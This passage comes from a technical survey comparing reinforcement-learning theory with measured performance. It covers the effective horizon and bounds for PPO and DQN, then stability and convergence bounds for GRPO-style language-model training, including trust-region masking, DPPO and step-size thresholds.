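- With sparse rewards, only the complete sequence earns anything. After a correct first action, random play finds the reward with probability $2^{-49}$. GORP can do little better than try every sequence, so $H$ is about 50.
- With dense rewards, each correct action earns 1 until the first mistake, after which nothing does. A correct first action always leads to a return of at least 1 and a wrong one to 0. A single trial of each is enough, so $H=1$ and the total cost is 5,000 steps.
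- With delayed rewards, the agent collects the same total only at the end of the episode. The trials run to the end anyway, so $H$ is still 1.

In the last case, the effective horizon differs from an older measure, the effective planning window $W$, which is how many steps ahead an agent must consider rewards to act optimally. The bound based on $W$ is $T^2A^W$. The window is 1 with dense rewards and 50 with delayed ones, although the best action is equally easy to find with random trials in both.

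For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case bound exceeds $10^{25}$ training steps. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that $H$ is at most 10.2, which corresponds to about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so this estimate is more than 100 times too high, while the worst-case bound is more than $10^{19}$ times too high.

### How well the bounds predicted PPO and DQN

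$T^2A^H$ is GORP's sample complexity by definition, so it is not a guarantee for PPO or DQN. It could still predict how they perform, and the exact tables made it possible to compare its predictions with those of four other bounds. The covering length $L$ in the table is the number of random episodes an agent needs for a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms give a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried.

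A rank correlation of 1 means that a bound ranks the tasks correctly by difficulty, and 0 means that its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The typical error is the factor by which the bound differed from the measured number of steps in the median task. Both figures cover only tasks that the algorithm solved.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN |
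|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $TA^T/2$ | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.15 |
| UCB, $SAT$ | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Covering length, $TL$ | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 |
| Planning window, $T^2A^W$ | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon, $T^2A^H$ | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 |
| Measured steps of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon ranked tasks by difficulty for PPO about as well as DQN's actual results did. The UCB bound was closer in size to the actual results, but its ranking correlated only weakly with the actual ranking, since a task with many states isn't necessarily hard for an agent that doesn't need to visit them all.

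The researchers also used each bound to predict whether an algorithm would solve a task, choosing the cutoff that worked best. For PPO, predictions based on the effective horizon were correct for 86% of tasks and those based on the worst-case bound for 63%, while always guessing "solved" would have been correct for 61%. For DQN, the effective horizon's predictions were again correct for 86% of tasks, but those based on the covering length and the planning window were each correct for 85%.

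Predicting the effect of a change to a task is harder, and more useful to practitioners. One such change is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards that guide the agent without changing which policy is optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual one. The correlation for the effective horizon was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The correlation for the planning window was lower for PPO, at 0.20, but higher for DQN, at 0.70.

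Laidlaw and colleagues call the effective horizon's predictions here accurate, which seems generous. They were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. The bounds that ignore rewards predict no change from shaping, and they were typically off by factors of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon gave some indication of which tasks shaping would help most, but assuming that shaping made no difference would usually have given a closer estimate of the actual training time.

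Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations of the measure. Computing it requires the full table of the task, and anyone who has that table can calculate the optimal policy directly, so the measure is better for explaining benchmark results than for forecasting whether a new project will work. The theory also doesn't account for a neural network's ability to generalise what it learned in one state to similar states, because GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is enough in a deterministic task.

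For full-length Atari games, the tables would be too large to build, but GORP can still run. On deterministic versions of seven games, it beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in three more. This supports the explanation more directly than a correlation does, because a method that only estimates the value of acting at random was competitive with deep RL on several of its standard tests.

### What this implies for convergence theory

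The tabular Q-learning theorem guarantees convergence on all 155 BRIDGE tasks, including the 60 that PPO didn't solve, as long as the agent keeps exploring and uses suitable step sizes. The effective horizon is more informative about which tasks PPO will solve because it concerns how many samples an algorithm needs instead of whether it eventually converges, and because it uses properties measured on the actual task instead of assuming the worst possible one.

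Convergence theorems could use measured properties too. The policy gradient rates depend on quantities such as the distribution mismatch coefficient and the lowest probability of the best action during training. Someone could compute these for real tasks and check whether they predict training time. The covering length is also specific to each task, but it predicted PPO's training time poorly, so these quantities may fail too. To predict training time, a bound needs to depend on the feature of the task that makes learning slow.

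### Random outcomes and neural networks

GORP must return to exactly the same state repeatedly, which it usually can't do in a task with random outcomes. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL ("shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning"), an algorithm that replaces the repeated trials with a neural network.

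With $k=1$, SQIRL acts at random and trains a network to predict the total reward that follows each state and action. It uses the network to choose the first action of every episode, freezes that part of the policy, and collects new data to learn how to choose the second. With a larger $k$, it also applies $k-1$ rounds of value iteration, each time training the network on targets computed from its previous predictions.

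The proof assumes only that the network predicts well on new examples from the same distribution as its training data, and that its errors do not grow too much from one round of value iteration to the next. The first condition is ordinary supervised learning, which neural networks are known to do well. SQIRL can rely on it because the policy that collects the data stays fixed during each stage. SQIRL also limits the danger of bootstrapping by doing it at most four times per stage in the experiments, instead of indefinitely as in the two-state example of the deadly triad.

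The resulting bound is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon, but it is still far too large to guarantee success in practice. Up to constants and logarithms, it contains the factor $k\,5^k\,T^3d$, where $d$ measures the flexibility of the network and is roughly at least the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, a horizon of 50 and $k=1$, this factor alone is about 600 billion, while the experiments ran for five million steps.

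For those experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues added randomness to the BRIDGE tasks by repeating the agent's previous action with 25% probability at each step. In more than half the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26.

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. Its training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with only 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. This suggests that the same tasks are easy for all three algorithms, probably for related reasons.

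This evidence is less direct than the deterministic results. The researchers compared the algorithms' training times with each other, not with a number computed from the theory beforehand. Predicting PPO's performance this way requires running SQIRL, and one could run PPO instead. The researchers also searched for the best $k$ and $m$ for each task but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep RL, not as a practical competitor.

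### Later uses of the random-policy idea

Karwowski and Douglas (2025) reached a similar idea from a different direction in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. They studied policies made by conditioning a model of an agent's usual behaviour on success. Such a policy chooses actions as if the agent will return to its usual behaviour afterwards, which is the robot's mistake in the poor patch. They call this mismatch incoherence and suggest that it explains why the effective horizon works, because deep RL may approximate such policies and fail where the mismatch matters.

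The test supports this only weakly. In 140 small random MDPs, incoherence had a correlation of 0.244 with an estimate of the effective horizon and 0.395 with the share of actions on which the optimal policy differs from the greedy policy based on random play. The largest MDP had 122 states, and the experiment did not train any deep RL agents, so it compares theoretical measures with each other without testing them against practice.

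He, Ye and colleagues (2025) made more ambitious use of the random policy's Q-function, applying it to language models. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, they proved that acting greedily on this function is always optimal when a task has no randomness, different actions never lead back to the same state, and the only reward is a fixed amount for a correct final answer. Generating text for a maths problem meets these conditions. An action's Q-value is then proportional to the probability that random continuations reach a correct answer, so it is above 0 exactly when a correct answer is still reachable. Always choosing the action with the highest value therefore avoids dead ends whenever possible.

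However, the theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed to estimate these values. The sparse-reward task above also satisfies the theorem's conditions, with $H$ about as long as the full horizon. Random tokens almost never form a correct solution to a maths problem, so nearly every estimated value would be 0.

The practical algorithm, ROVER, avoids this by learning from answers generated by a pretrained model. It represents Q-values by how much the model's log-probabilities have changed, and gives every token credit based on the whole answer's score minus the group average. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ROVER beat the best of four established methods on three sets of competition problems by 8.2 percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by 16.8 points with 256 attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 36.5% across seven benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for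 GRPO.

The theorem clearly suggested the design, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement it explains. ROVER also uses a different loss function from GRPO and has no clipping, and the pretrained model does the exploration that would be infeasible for the random policy in the theorem.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

The effective horizon assigns one number to a task, regardless of the algorithm used. But which algorithm is better may depend on how much data is available. Korkmaz (2026) proved in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that the ranking of algorithms can reverse as the amount of data changes, even with linear function approximation.

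The proof uses an existing result about regret, the reward lost during learning compared with an optimal policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, regret after $K$ episodes is at best about

$$d\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{d}\,I\,K$$

in the hardest tasks of a given kind. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $I$ measures how badly the features fit the results of Bellman updates. A larger model usually has a larger $d$ and a smaller $I$. The first term is the cost of learning more weights, and dominates early on. The second is the cost of a poor fit, and dominates in the long run.

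| Model | Regret after 10,000 episodes | Regret after 100 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Small: $d=25$, $I=0.02$ | 3,500 | 10.3 million |
| Large: $d=100$, $I=0.0001$ | 10,010 | 1.1 million |

The small model is ahead for roughly the first 570,000 episodes. Someone relying on a theorem about the limit of infinite data would choose the large model, which is the wrong choice for training on fewer episodes than that. The proof compares the hardest tasks in different families, so it shows that rankings can reverse but doesn't predict when this will happen in a particular game.

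Korkmaz then compared algorithms on Atari with 100,000 interactions and with 200 million frames. One was the dueling network from 2016, a DQN variant that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of its actions. Three others, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average, and researchers had developed them for the larger budget. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, the dueling network's median score with 100,000 interactions was 0.230, compared with 0.094 for C51, 0.082 for QRDQN and 0.053 for IQN. The reversal is less clear in the mean scores, where C51 was slightly ahead of the dueling network, 0.311 to 0.292.

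These rankings matter because researchers had assumed that the best algorithms at 200 million frames would also be the strongest baselines at 100,000 interactions. DRQ, which trains on altered copies of the game images, builds on the dueling network. Its original paper, however, compared it with a version of Rainbow, which learns return distributions, and reported an 82% improvement. Korkmaz compared DRQ's published score with that of the dueling network, using the same hyperparameters, and found an 11% improvement.

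## Stability and convergence bounds in language-model training

Agents that fail at Atari games usually stop improving. Language models trained with GRPO or similar methods can also collapse, quickly losing the performance they had gained. Training large models is expensive, so a theorem showing which updates are safe would be valuable. Several recent papers offer such theorems, most based on the improvement bound behind TRPO.

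### Text generation as a decision process

In the token-level MDP, the state $s_t$ is the text so far and the action $y_t$ is the next token, so transitions are deterministic. The reward $R$ comes only after the last token. In maths training, it is usually 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Every response has a maximum length $T$, so no discounting is needed. If the model uses tools or talks to a user, the tool outputs and user replies also become part of the text, and transitions are no longer deterministic.

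For a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\bar r_{i,t}\hat A_i\big),\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The ratio $r_{i,t}$ and the clipped ratio $\bar r_{i,t}$ are the same as in PPO. Many versions also subtract a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

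If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Each token's weight is its answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. If the correct answer has 100 tokens, each has a weight of 0.0173, whether it is part of an irrelevant sentence or the step that solved the problem.

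### Identical weights, different probabilities

Developers usually run the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers quickly, and a training framework such as PyTorch FSDP computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities, which is called the training-inference mismatch. Because of this mismatch, GRPO learns partly off-policy even if it discards each batch after a single update.

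In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the mismatch to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s first and then 100 gives 101. The two programs add numbers in different orders and often store them with different precision.

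Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can magnify these differences. Such a model sends each token to the few subnetworks, called experts, that have the highest scores for it. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.9 in the inference engine and about 0.001 in the training framework. They put the ratio at about 900, but they define it as training probability divided by inference probability, which gives about 0.001.

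A ratio of 900 can arise in the opposite case, when the engine generates a token that is unlikely under its own probabilities but likely under the training framework's. PPO's clipping does not limit this ratio if the answer was wrong, so a numerical discrepancy between the engine and the framework can make the token's gradient 900 times as large.

Small differences also matter in long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If one program's probabilities are 0.1% higher at each of 4,096 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is 60 times as high. Many systems also generate answers with slightly old weights while training continues, which adds a further difference.

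### Why the error bound grows with the square of the length

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the answers and $\pi$ the policy in training. The error is the difference between the true gain, which depends on texts that $\pi$ would generate, and the surrogate, which uses texts that $\mu$ generated. Li and colleagues bound this error position by position as follows.

1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest TV distance between the two policies at any token. With rewards between 0 and 1, no advantage is larger than 1 in size, so $\pi$'s expected advantage at a token lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$.
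2. Each token adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance between the texts that $\mu$ and $\pi$ write. By position $t$, this distance is at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$.
3. Averages of a quantity between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ can differ by at most $4\varepsilon$ times the distance between the distributions. The error at position $t$ is therefore at most $4(t-1)\varepsilon^2$.

Adding up all positions gives

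$$|\text{error}|\;\le\;4\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\;=\;2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2\;\le\;T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, and the last step is Pinsker's inequality. The square appears because an earlier difference in the text can combine with a later difference in the policy, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the length.

With $\delta=0.0001$, the bound is 0.99 for a 100-token answer and 1,677 for a 4,096-token answer. The average reward can't change by more than 1, so the second bound is vacuous.

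Qi and colleagues derive the same quadratic bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate gain is at most $T\varepsilon$, so it can exceed the penalty only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2(T-1))$. For $T = 4{,}096$ tokens, this limit is about 0.00012, far smaller than the changes clipping allows.

They also derive a second bound, which they correctly call tighter for long answers. Its penalty is four times the expected sum of the TV distances at all tokens. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound can limit how much an update harms the model, but it can never certify an improvement. Moving probability $\varepsilon$ between tokens whose values differ by at most 1 gains at most $\varepsilon$, so the surrogate can't exceed the expected sum of the distances, which is only a quarter of the penalty.

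### Tighter bounds and masked answers

Li and colleagues tightened the quadratic bound in several ways. They capped $(t-1)\varepsilon$ at 1, because a TV distance can't exceed 1. They also applied Pinsker's inequality to the whole text so far, which makes their bound on the distance grow with the square root of the text's length. Their best result replaces this growing bound with a single distance between complete answers. The table gives the values for 4,096 tokens, a token-level KL of at most 0.0001 and a KL of 0.01 for complete answers. The last column also assumes TV distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for complete answers.

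| Bound | Growth with length | From KL alone | With TV distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| Distance capped at 1 | $T$ | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker on the text so far | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Distance between complete answers | $T$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues report a 409-fold improvement, from 1,677 to 4.1, but a factor of two comes from the extra information about TV distances. Within either column, the improvement is about 205-fold.

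They also call the new guarantee non-vacuous, although 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible change in reward. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound at the same settings. If complete answers differ by a TV distance of 0.05, the average reward can't change by more than 0.05. For the new guarantee to certify an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain above 4.1, which is more than 80 times the largest gain possible at that distance.

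Trust Region Masking, the method that goes with these bounds, computes the KL divergence between the two programs' probability distributions at every token. If any token exceeds a threshold, the method leaves the entire answer out of the gradient. Li and colleagues tested it with GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, using competition maths problems and groups of 16 answers. Training stayed stable with a limit of 0.05 on the maximum KL per token or 0.001 on the average KL. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. PPO clipping produced a larger mismatch and worse scores than importance weighting without clipping.

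The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the table. If a developer knows only that no token exceeds this threshold, even the tighter bounds allow an error of about 2,600. For the bounds to guarantee an error below 1, the threshold would have to be about 0.000003, so the thresholds that worked did not come from the bounds.

Li and colleagues explain in a remark after their theorem that the guarantee also requires the KL to stay below the threshold in every text the model could produce. Masking cannot enforce this condition, because the bound is invalid if any possible text violates it, even if the answers that do are removed from training. If no text violates it, masking removes nothing. They conclude that masking is useful for testing the condition and for making the gradient less noisy. They recommend checking that training accepts more than 70% of answers, but by their own reasoning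 a single rejected answer shows that the condition is false.

They give a different bound for that case, which subtracts the rejection rate and other terms from the guaranteed gain. With 30% of answers rejected, it subtracts at least 0.3 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

Masking is also more likely to reject long answers. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, masking rejects about 1% of 100-token answers but 34% of 4,096-token answers. Li and colleagues propose versions that correct for length.

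### Which updates cause collapse

Li and colleagues argue that masking single tokens is not enough, because one bad token makes the whole answer unreliable for estimating the true reward. Qi and colleagues nevertheless stabilized training with a token-level mask, which replaces PPO's clipping in their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO).

Clipping allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, as explained earlier, but blocks a further rise when a token's probability has gone from 0.00001 to 0.001, because the ratio is 100. A simple version of DPPO instead limits the absolute change in the generated token's probability, which is 0.19 in the first case and 0.00099 in the second. A limit of 0.1 would block the first update and allow the second.

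This is still a rough estimate of the TV distance. If the generated token keeps its probability while the probabilities of other tokens change, the estimate is zero. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same, which suggests that such cases matter little in practice.

Qi and colleagues tested what makes training unstable by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset. They selected problems that the model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them, and DPPO came close. Two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew, even though language-model training uses very low learning rates, typically around $10^{-6}$.

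A trust region did not prevent collapse when it was measured from the wrong reference probabilities. Many open-source systems recompute the old policy's token probabilities in the training framework and limit how far the new policy moves from those. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 in the inference engine but 0.3 in the training framework. Before the first update, the recomputed ratio is exactly 1, so the limit doesn't detect the mismatch. DPPO compares the new probability with the engine's 0.9 and measures a difference of 0.6. When Qi and colleagues changed only DPPO's reference to the recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

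Theory was useful here because it identified the correct reference point for the trust region. The improvement bound concerns the distance from the policy that actually generated the data, which in practice includes the inference software. However, the bound is far too loose to determine the trust region's size. Qi and colleagues add that skipping the recomputation can cut training compute by about 25%.

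They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse. Starting from an unstable method without a trust region, they blocked updates only on tokens in below-average answers, and only if the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, but a limit of 0.8 did not, nor did a limit of 0.5 relative to the recomputed probabilities. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the limit of 0.5.

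Blocking these updates prevented the collapse, which is better evidence about the cause than a correlation would be. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages its existing knowledge, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The limit that worked is about 4,000 times the largest TV distance at which the quadratic bound could guarantee an improvement for 4,096 tokens.

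The five large experiments mentioned earlier trained Qwen3 models on about 13,000 maths problems. Four used versions of a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, and the fifth used an 8-billion-parameter dense model. DPPO reached better final scores than GRPO, which became unstable on the MoE model that had already been trained to reason. CISPO, which has no trust region, became unstable on the MoE base model.

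Developers of MoE models often use router replay, which records the inference engine's choice of experts and repeats it during training. DPPO performed better without router replay than the other methods did with it, and adding router replay improved DPPO further. DPPO also raised reward faster than GRPO in two experiments where a learned reward model scored open-ended answers.

Li and colleagues' results partly support these findings. Working separately, they also stabilized a Qwen3 model by measuring divergence from the inference engine's probabilities and found that PPO clipping did not control the mismatch. But they tested a different masking rule, so their experiments do not replicate DPPO.

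### Truncating the importance weights

Another response to the mismatch is to weight each token by the ratio of its training probability to its inference probability, which corrects for generating the data with the inference program instead of the training program. Large ratios make the gradient noisy, so truncated importance sampling caps them. Feng Yao and others proposed it for this mismatch in 2025, in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*.

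Capping the weights reduces noise but adds bias. Suppose a token has probability 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.1 in the training framework. A weight of 100 restores its correct share of 0.1, but with a cap of 2 its share is only 0.002. Tokens that the engine rarely generates are the most likely to lose weight this way.

In the test on 1,460 problems, Qi and colleagues found that both methods that truncated importance weights collapsed earlier and scored much lower than their untruncated versions. They suspect that truncation's bias against rare tokens is the cause. Because the comparison was with untruncated weights and not with leaving the mismatch uncorrected, the result does not show that Yao and others were wrong to correct for it. The result also comes from one small model, and the methods without truncation eventually collapsed too. It supports only the limited practical conclusion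 that truncating importance weights is not a substitute for a trust region.

A related experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model supports the explanation. When Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, training became much more efficient. Removing both limits worked best, while removing only the lower limit gave fast early progress, but performance later dropped as the model's answers lost their variety.

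### A threshold for the step size

The bounds above concern single updates, but other theorems describe where a whole training run ends up. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong.

They begin with a single prompt that the model answers correctly with probability $J$. The gradient gap is the average gradient of log-probability over correct answers minus the average over wrong ones. The ordinary policy gradient equals this gap multiplied by $J(1-J)$. If an update moves the parameters a distance $\eta$, and $m$ measures how well its direction agrees with the gap, then

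$$\left|\;\text{change in }\log\frac{J}{1-J}\;-\;\eta\,m\;\right|\;\le\;(L+8G^2)\,\eta^2$$

$G$ bounds the size of the gradients, and $L$ bounds how quickly they change as the parameters move. A step's expected gain grows in proportion to $\eta$ and its possible harm in proportion to $\eta^2$, so the step is certain to help if $\eta$ is below $m/(L+8G^2)$. By the convergence theorem, $J$ approaches 1 if $\eta$ stays within half that limit at every step and the sum of $\eta m$ over the steps grows without bound.

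Suk and Duan also construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction, but steps that are too large drive the success rate to 0. Wrong answers are usually more varied than correct ones. An update can lower the average log-probability of wrong answers while making a few of them much more likely, so that the total probability of wrong answers rises.

The threshold that Suk and Duan call sharp is sharp only in how it scales. Failure in the constructed problem begins at $60\,m/(L+G^2)$, which is 540 to 960 times the largest step size covered by the convergence theorem. They acknowledge that the constants are loose. A developer cannot tell from these results whether a step size between the theorem's limit and the failure point is safe.

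In the more informative token-level analysis, the safe step size shrinks in proportion to answer length, which would explain why GRPO's division by length helps stabilize training. This conflicts with the reasoning behind Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division to avoid bias.

The safe step also shrinks in proportion to $1-J$ as the success rate $J$ rises, while GRPO's step shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$. The ratio of GRPO's step to the safe step is therefore three times as large at a 90% success rate as at 50%, and about ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training sometimes stalls below 100%.

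In their main language-model experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three maths datasets and plotted accuracy against the accumulated alignment between the updates and the gradient gap. The curves had roughly the predicted shape, but these experiments do not test either claim directly. A test of the threshold would need runs with step sizes on both sides of it.

It is also unclear whether those runs met the theorem's assumptions. Suk and Duan reasonably argue that gradient clipping and weight decay keep the parameters in a region where $G$ and $L$ are finite, but checking whether a step is below the threshold requires knowing their values. The GRPO formula they analyse also leaves out clipping and repeated updates on the same batch. The theorem did not change the algorithm in these experiments, though it suggests adapting the step size to each prompt, which is worth testing.

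### Training the last turn first

An agent that uses tools acts over several turns, and whether an early turn is good may depend on what the agent does later. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) analysed which common algorithms are guaranteed to converge in this setting. According to their analysis, PPO is guaranteed to converge if its value network is perfect, but GRPO has no such guarantee because it gives every turn the same advantage, measured from the start of the task. They argue that no mainstream method both avoids a value network and has a convergence guarantee for tasks with several turns.

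SeeUPO is designed to do both. It treats each turn as a separate agent and updates the turns in reverse order. Suppose a task involves searching for a flight and then booking it. SeeUPO updates the booking turn first, then reweights the sampled attempts to reflect the improved booking policy before updating the search turn. If each turn reaches its best policy given the later ones, working backwards gives the best policy for the whole task.

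The theorem requires separate parameters for each turn, but the experiments used one network for all of them. Updating the search turn can therefore change the booking policy that SeeUPO has just improved. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns. That may often be true, but capacity doesn't prevent an update for one turn from affecting another. Each turn also received clipped gradient updates, which may not reach the best policy before the algorithm moves on.

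So the guarantee does not cover the reported runs, but the theorem clearly influenced the design. Hu and colleagues tested the order of updates on Qwen3-14B with two benchmarks: AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests function calling. They also compared three ways of scaling the advantages. The table gives average success rates over four attempts per task.

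| Version of SeeUPO | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn first, advantages scaled by batch | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| First turn first, scaled by batch | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Random order, scaled by batch | 33.3% | 51.3% |
| Last turn first, scaled by group | 62.4% | 58.2% |
| Last turn first, not scaled | 39.9% | 54.3% |

The prediction about order was correct on both benchmarks, but whether a version had a convergence guarantee did not predict its performance. Scaling advantages by group, as GRPO does, breaks the convergence proof, yet it performed almost as well as scaling them by batch, which Hu and colleagues say preserves the proof. Unscaled advantages fit the theory most directly but performed much worse.

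Averaged over both benchmarks, SeeUPO reached 60.8% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 42.4% for GRPO and 39.4% for PPO. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, it reached 53.1%, compared with 42.8% for PPO and 40.9% for GRPO. PPO's guarantee, which assumes a perfect value network, therefore gave it no consistent advantage over GRPO. However, GRPO collapsed on AppWorld with the older model, while SeeUPO's training stayed stable in all four settings. SeeUPO's training steps took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's.

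### Infinite assumptions and thirty steps

The classical conditions for tabular Q-learning reappear in *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DPA-GRPO, trains two models to complete tax forms. A generator proposes a value for each line, and a verifier either accepts it or objects with an argument and evidence. The generator then keeps or revises its value.

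The training program has access to the correct values, so it can score both options at each decision. If the proposed value is wrong, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for objecting and 0 for staying silent. If the value is right, the rewards are reversed. The generator's reward for keeping or revising the value depends on whether the resulting value is correct.

Under the convergence theorem, training eventually follows a smooth path determined by both models' gradients, and any isolated, stable endpoint is a point where both gradients are zero. Further conditions are needed for such a point to be a local Nash equilibrium, where neither model can gain by making a small change on its own.

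The proof in the appendix assumes that:

- the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum;
- training updates both models infinitely often and visits every type of decision infinitely often;
- the bias from old data and small groups fades fast enough that its total effect, weighted by the step sizes, is finite.

The reported runs lasted at most 30 steps with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so the learning rates add up to at most 0.0003. A constant rate would violate the first condition even in an endless run. Thirty steps also can't show whether training would visit every type of decision infinitely often, and Yu and colleagues do not measure whether the bias fades. They state that the theory does not guarantee that finite training reaches an equilibrium.

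The convergence theorem did not change the algorithm either. A separate part of the analysis, more closely related to the design, shows that the verifier gets the most reward by objecting exactly when a value is wrong. This follows directly from the reward rule, without the convergence theorem. In the experiments, errors that the verifier missed fell from 55.3% to 37.2% of decisions, so the rewards had the intended effect. The gains in final accuracy over ordinary training were small. On held-out tax forms, DPA-GRPO reached 53% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 57% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 52% and 55% for the best methods that trained only a generator.

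## What the base model already covers, and how far training can go

GRPO has no special mechanism for exploration, and random tokens would almost never form a correct solution. Sampling from the model can still find correct solutions because pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has already moved nearly all of the probability onto a tiny share of possible texts, some of which are correct. ROVER also relied on pretraining.

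A correct answer has to appear before training can reinforce it. If a model solves a problem with probability one in a million, about 1.6 in 100,000 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. All answers in the other groups score 0, so those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. A run that trained on 128 such problems per step would take about 490 steps, on average, to produce its first correct answer.

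| Probability of a correct answer | Groups of 16 with both correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.997% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% |

Very easy problems have the same drawback, because at a success rate of 99%, only 15% of groups contain a wrong answer. A common response, described in NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), is to skip the prompts on which the model always succeeds or always fails.

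### Small gradients when rewards barely vary

Even with the exact gradient, such prompts would contribute little. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the gradient of the expected reward $V(x)$ for a prompt $x$:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\kappa\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers to that prompt, $L$ is the maximum answer length, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If every answer the model is likely to write scores 0.3, the gradient is close to zero, even if a much better answer exists. The softmax bandit with a rarely chosen best action is a special case of this.

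Razin and Zhou's bound is loose when rewards are 0 or 1. As the success rate falls from 50% to one in a million, $\sigma^{2/3}$ falls only about 63-fold, while the factor $J(1-J)$ in Suk and Duan's formula falls 250,000-fold. The signal can therefore fade much faster than the bound requires, though the bound also covers rewards that take many values.

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a poor average reward and almost no variation in reward. RL barely improved the rewards on these prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, improved them much more, because its gradient doesn't depend in the same way on what the model already writes. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy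 bonus was not enough to fix the problem.

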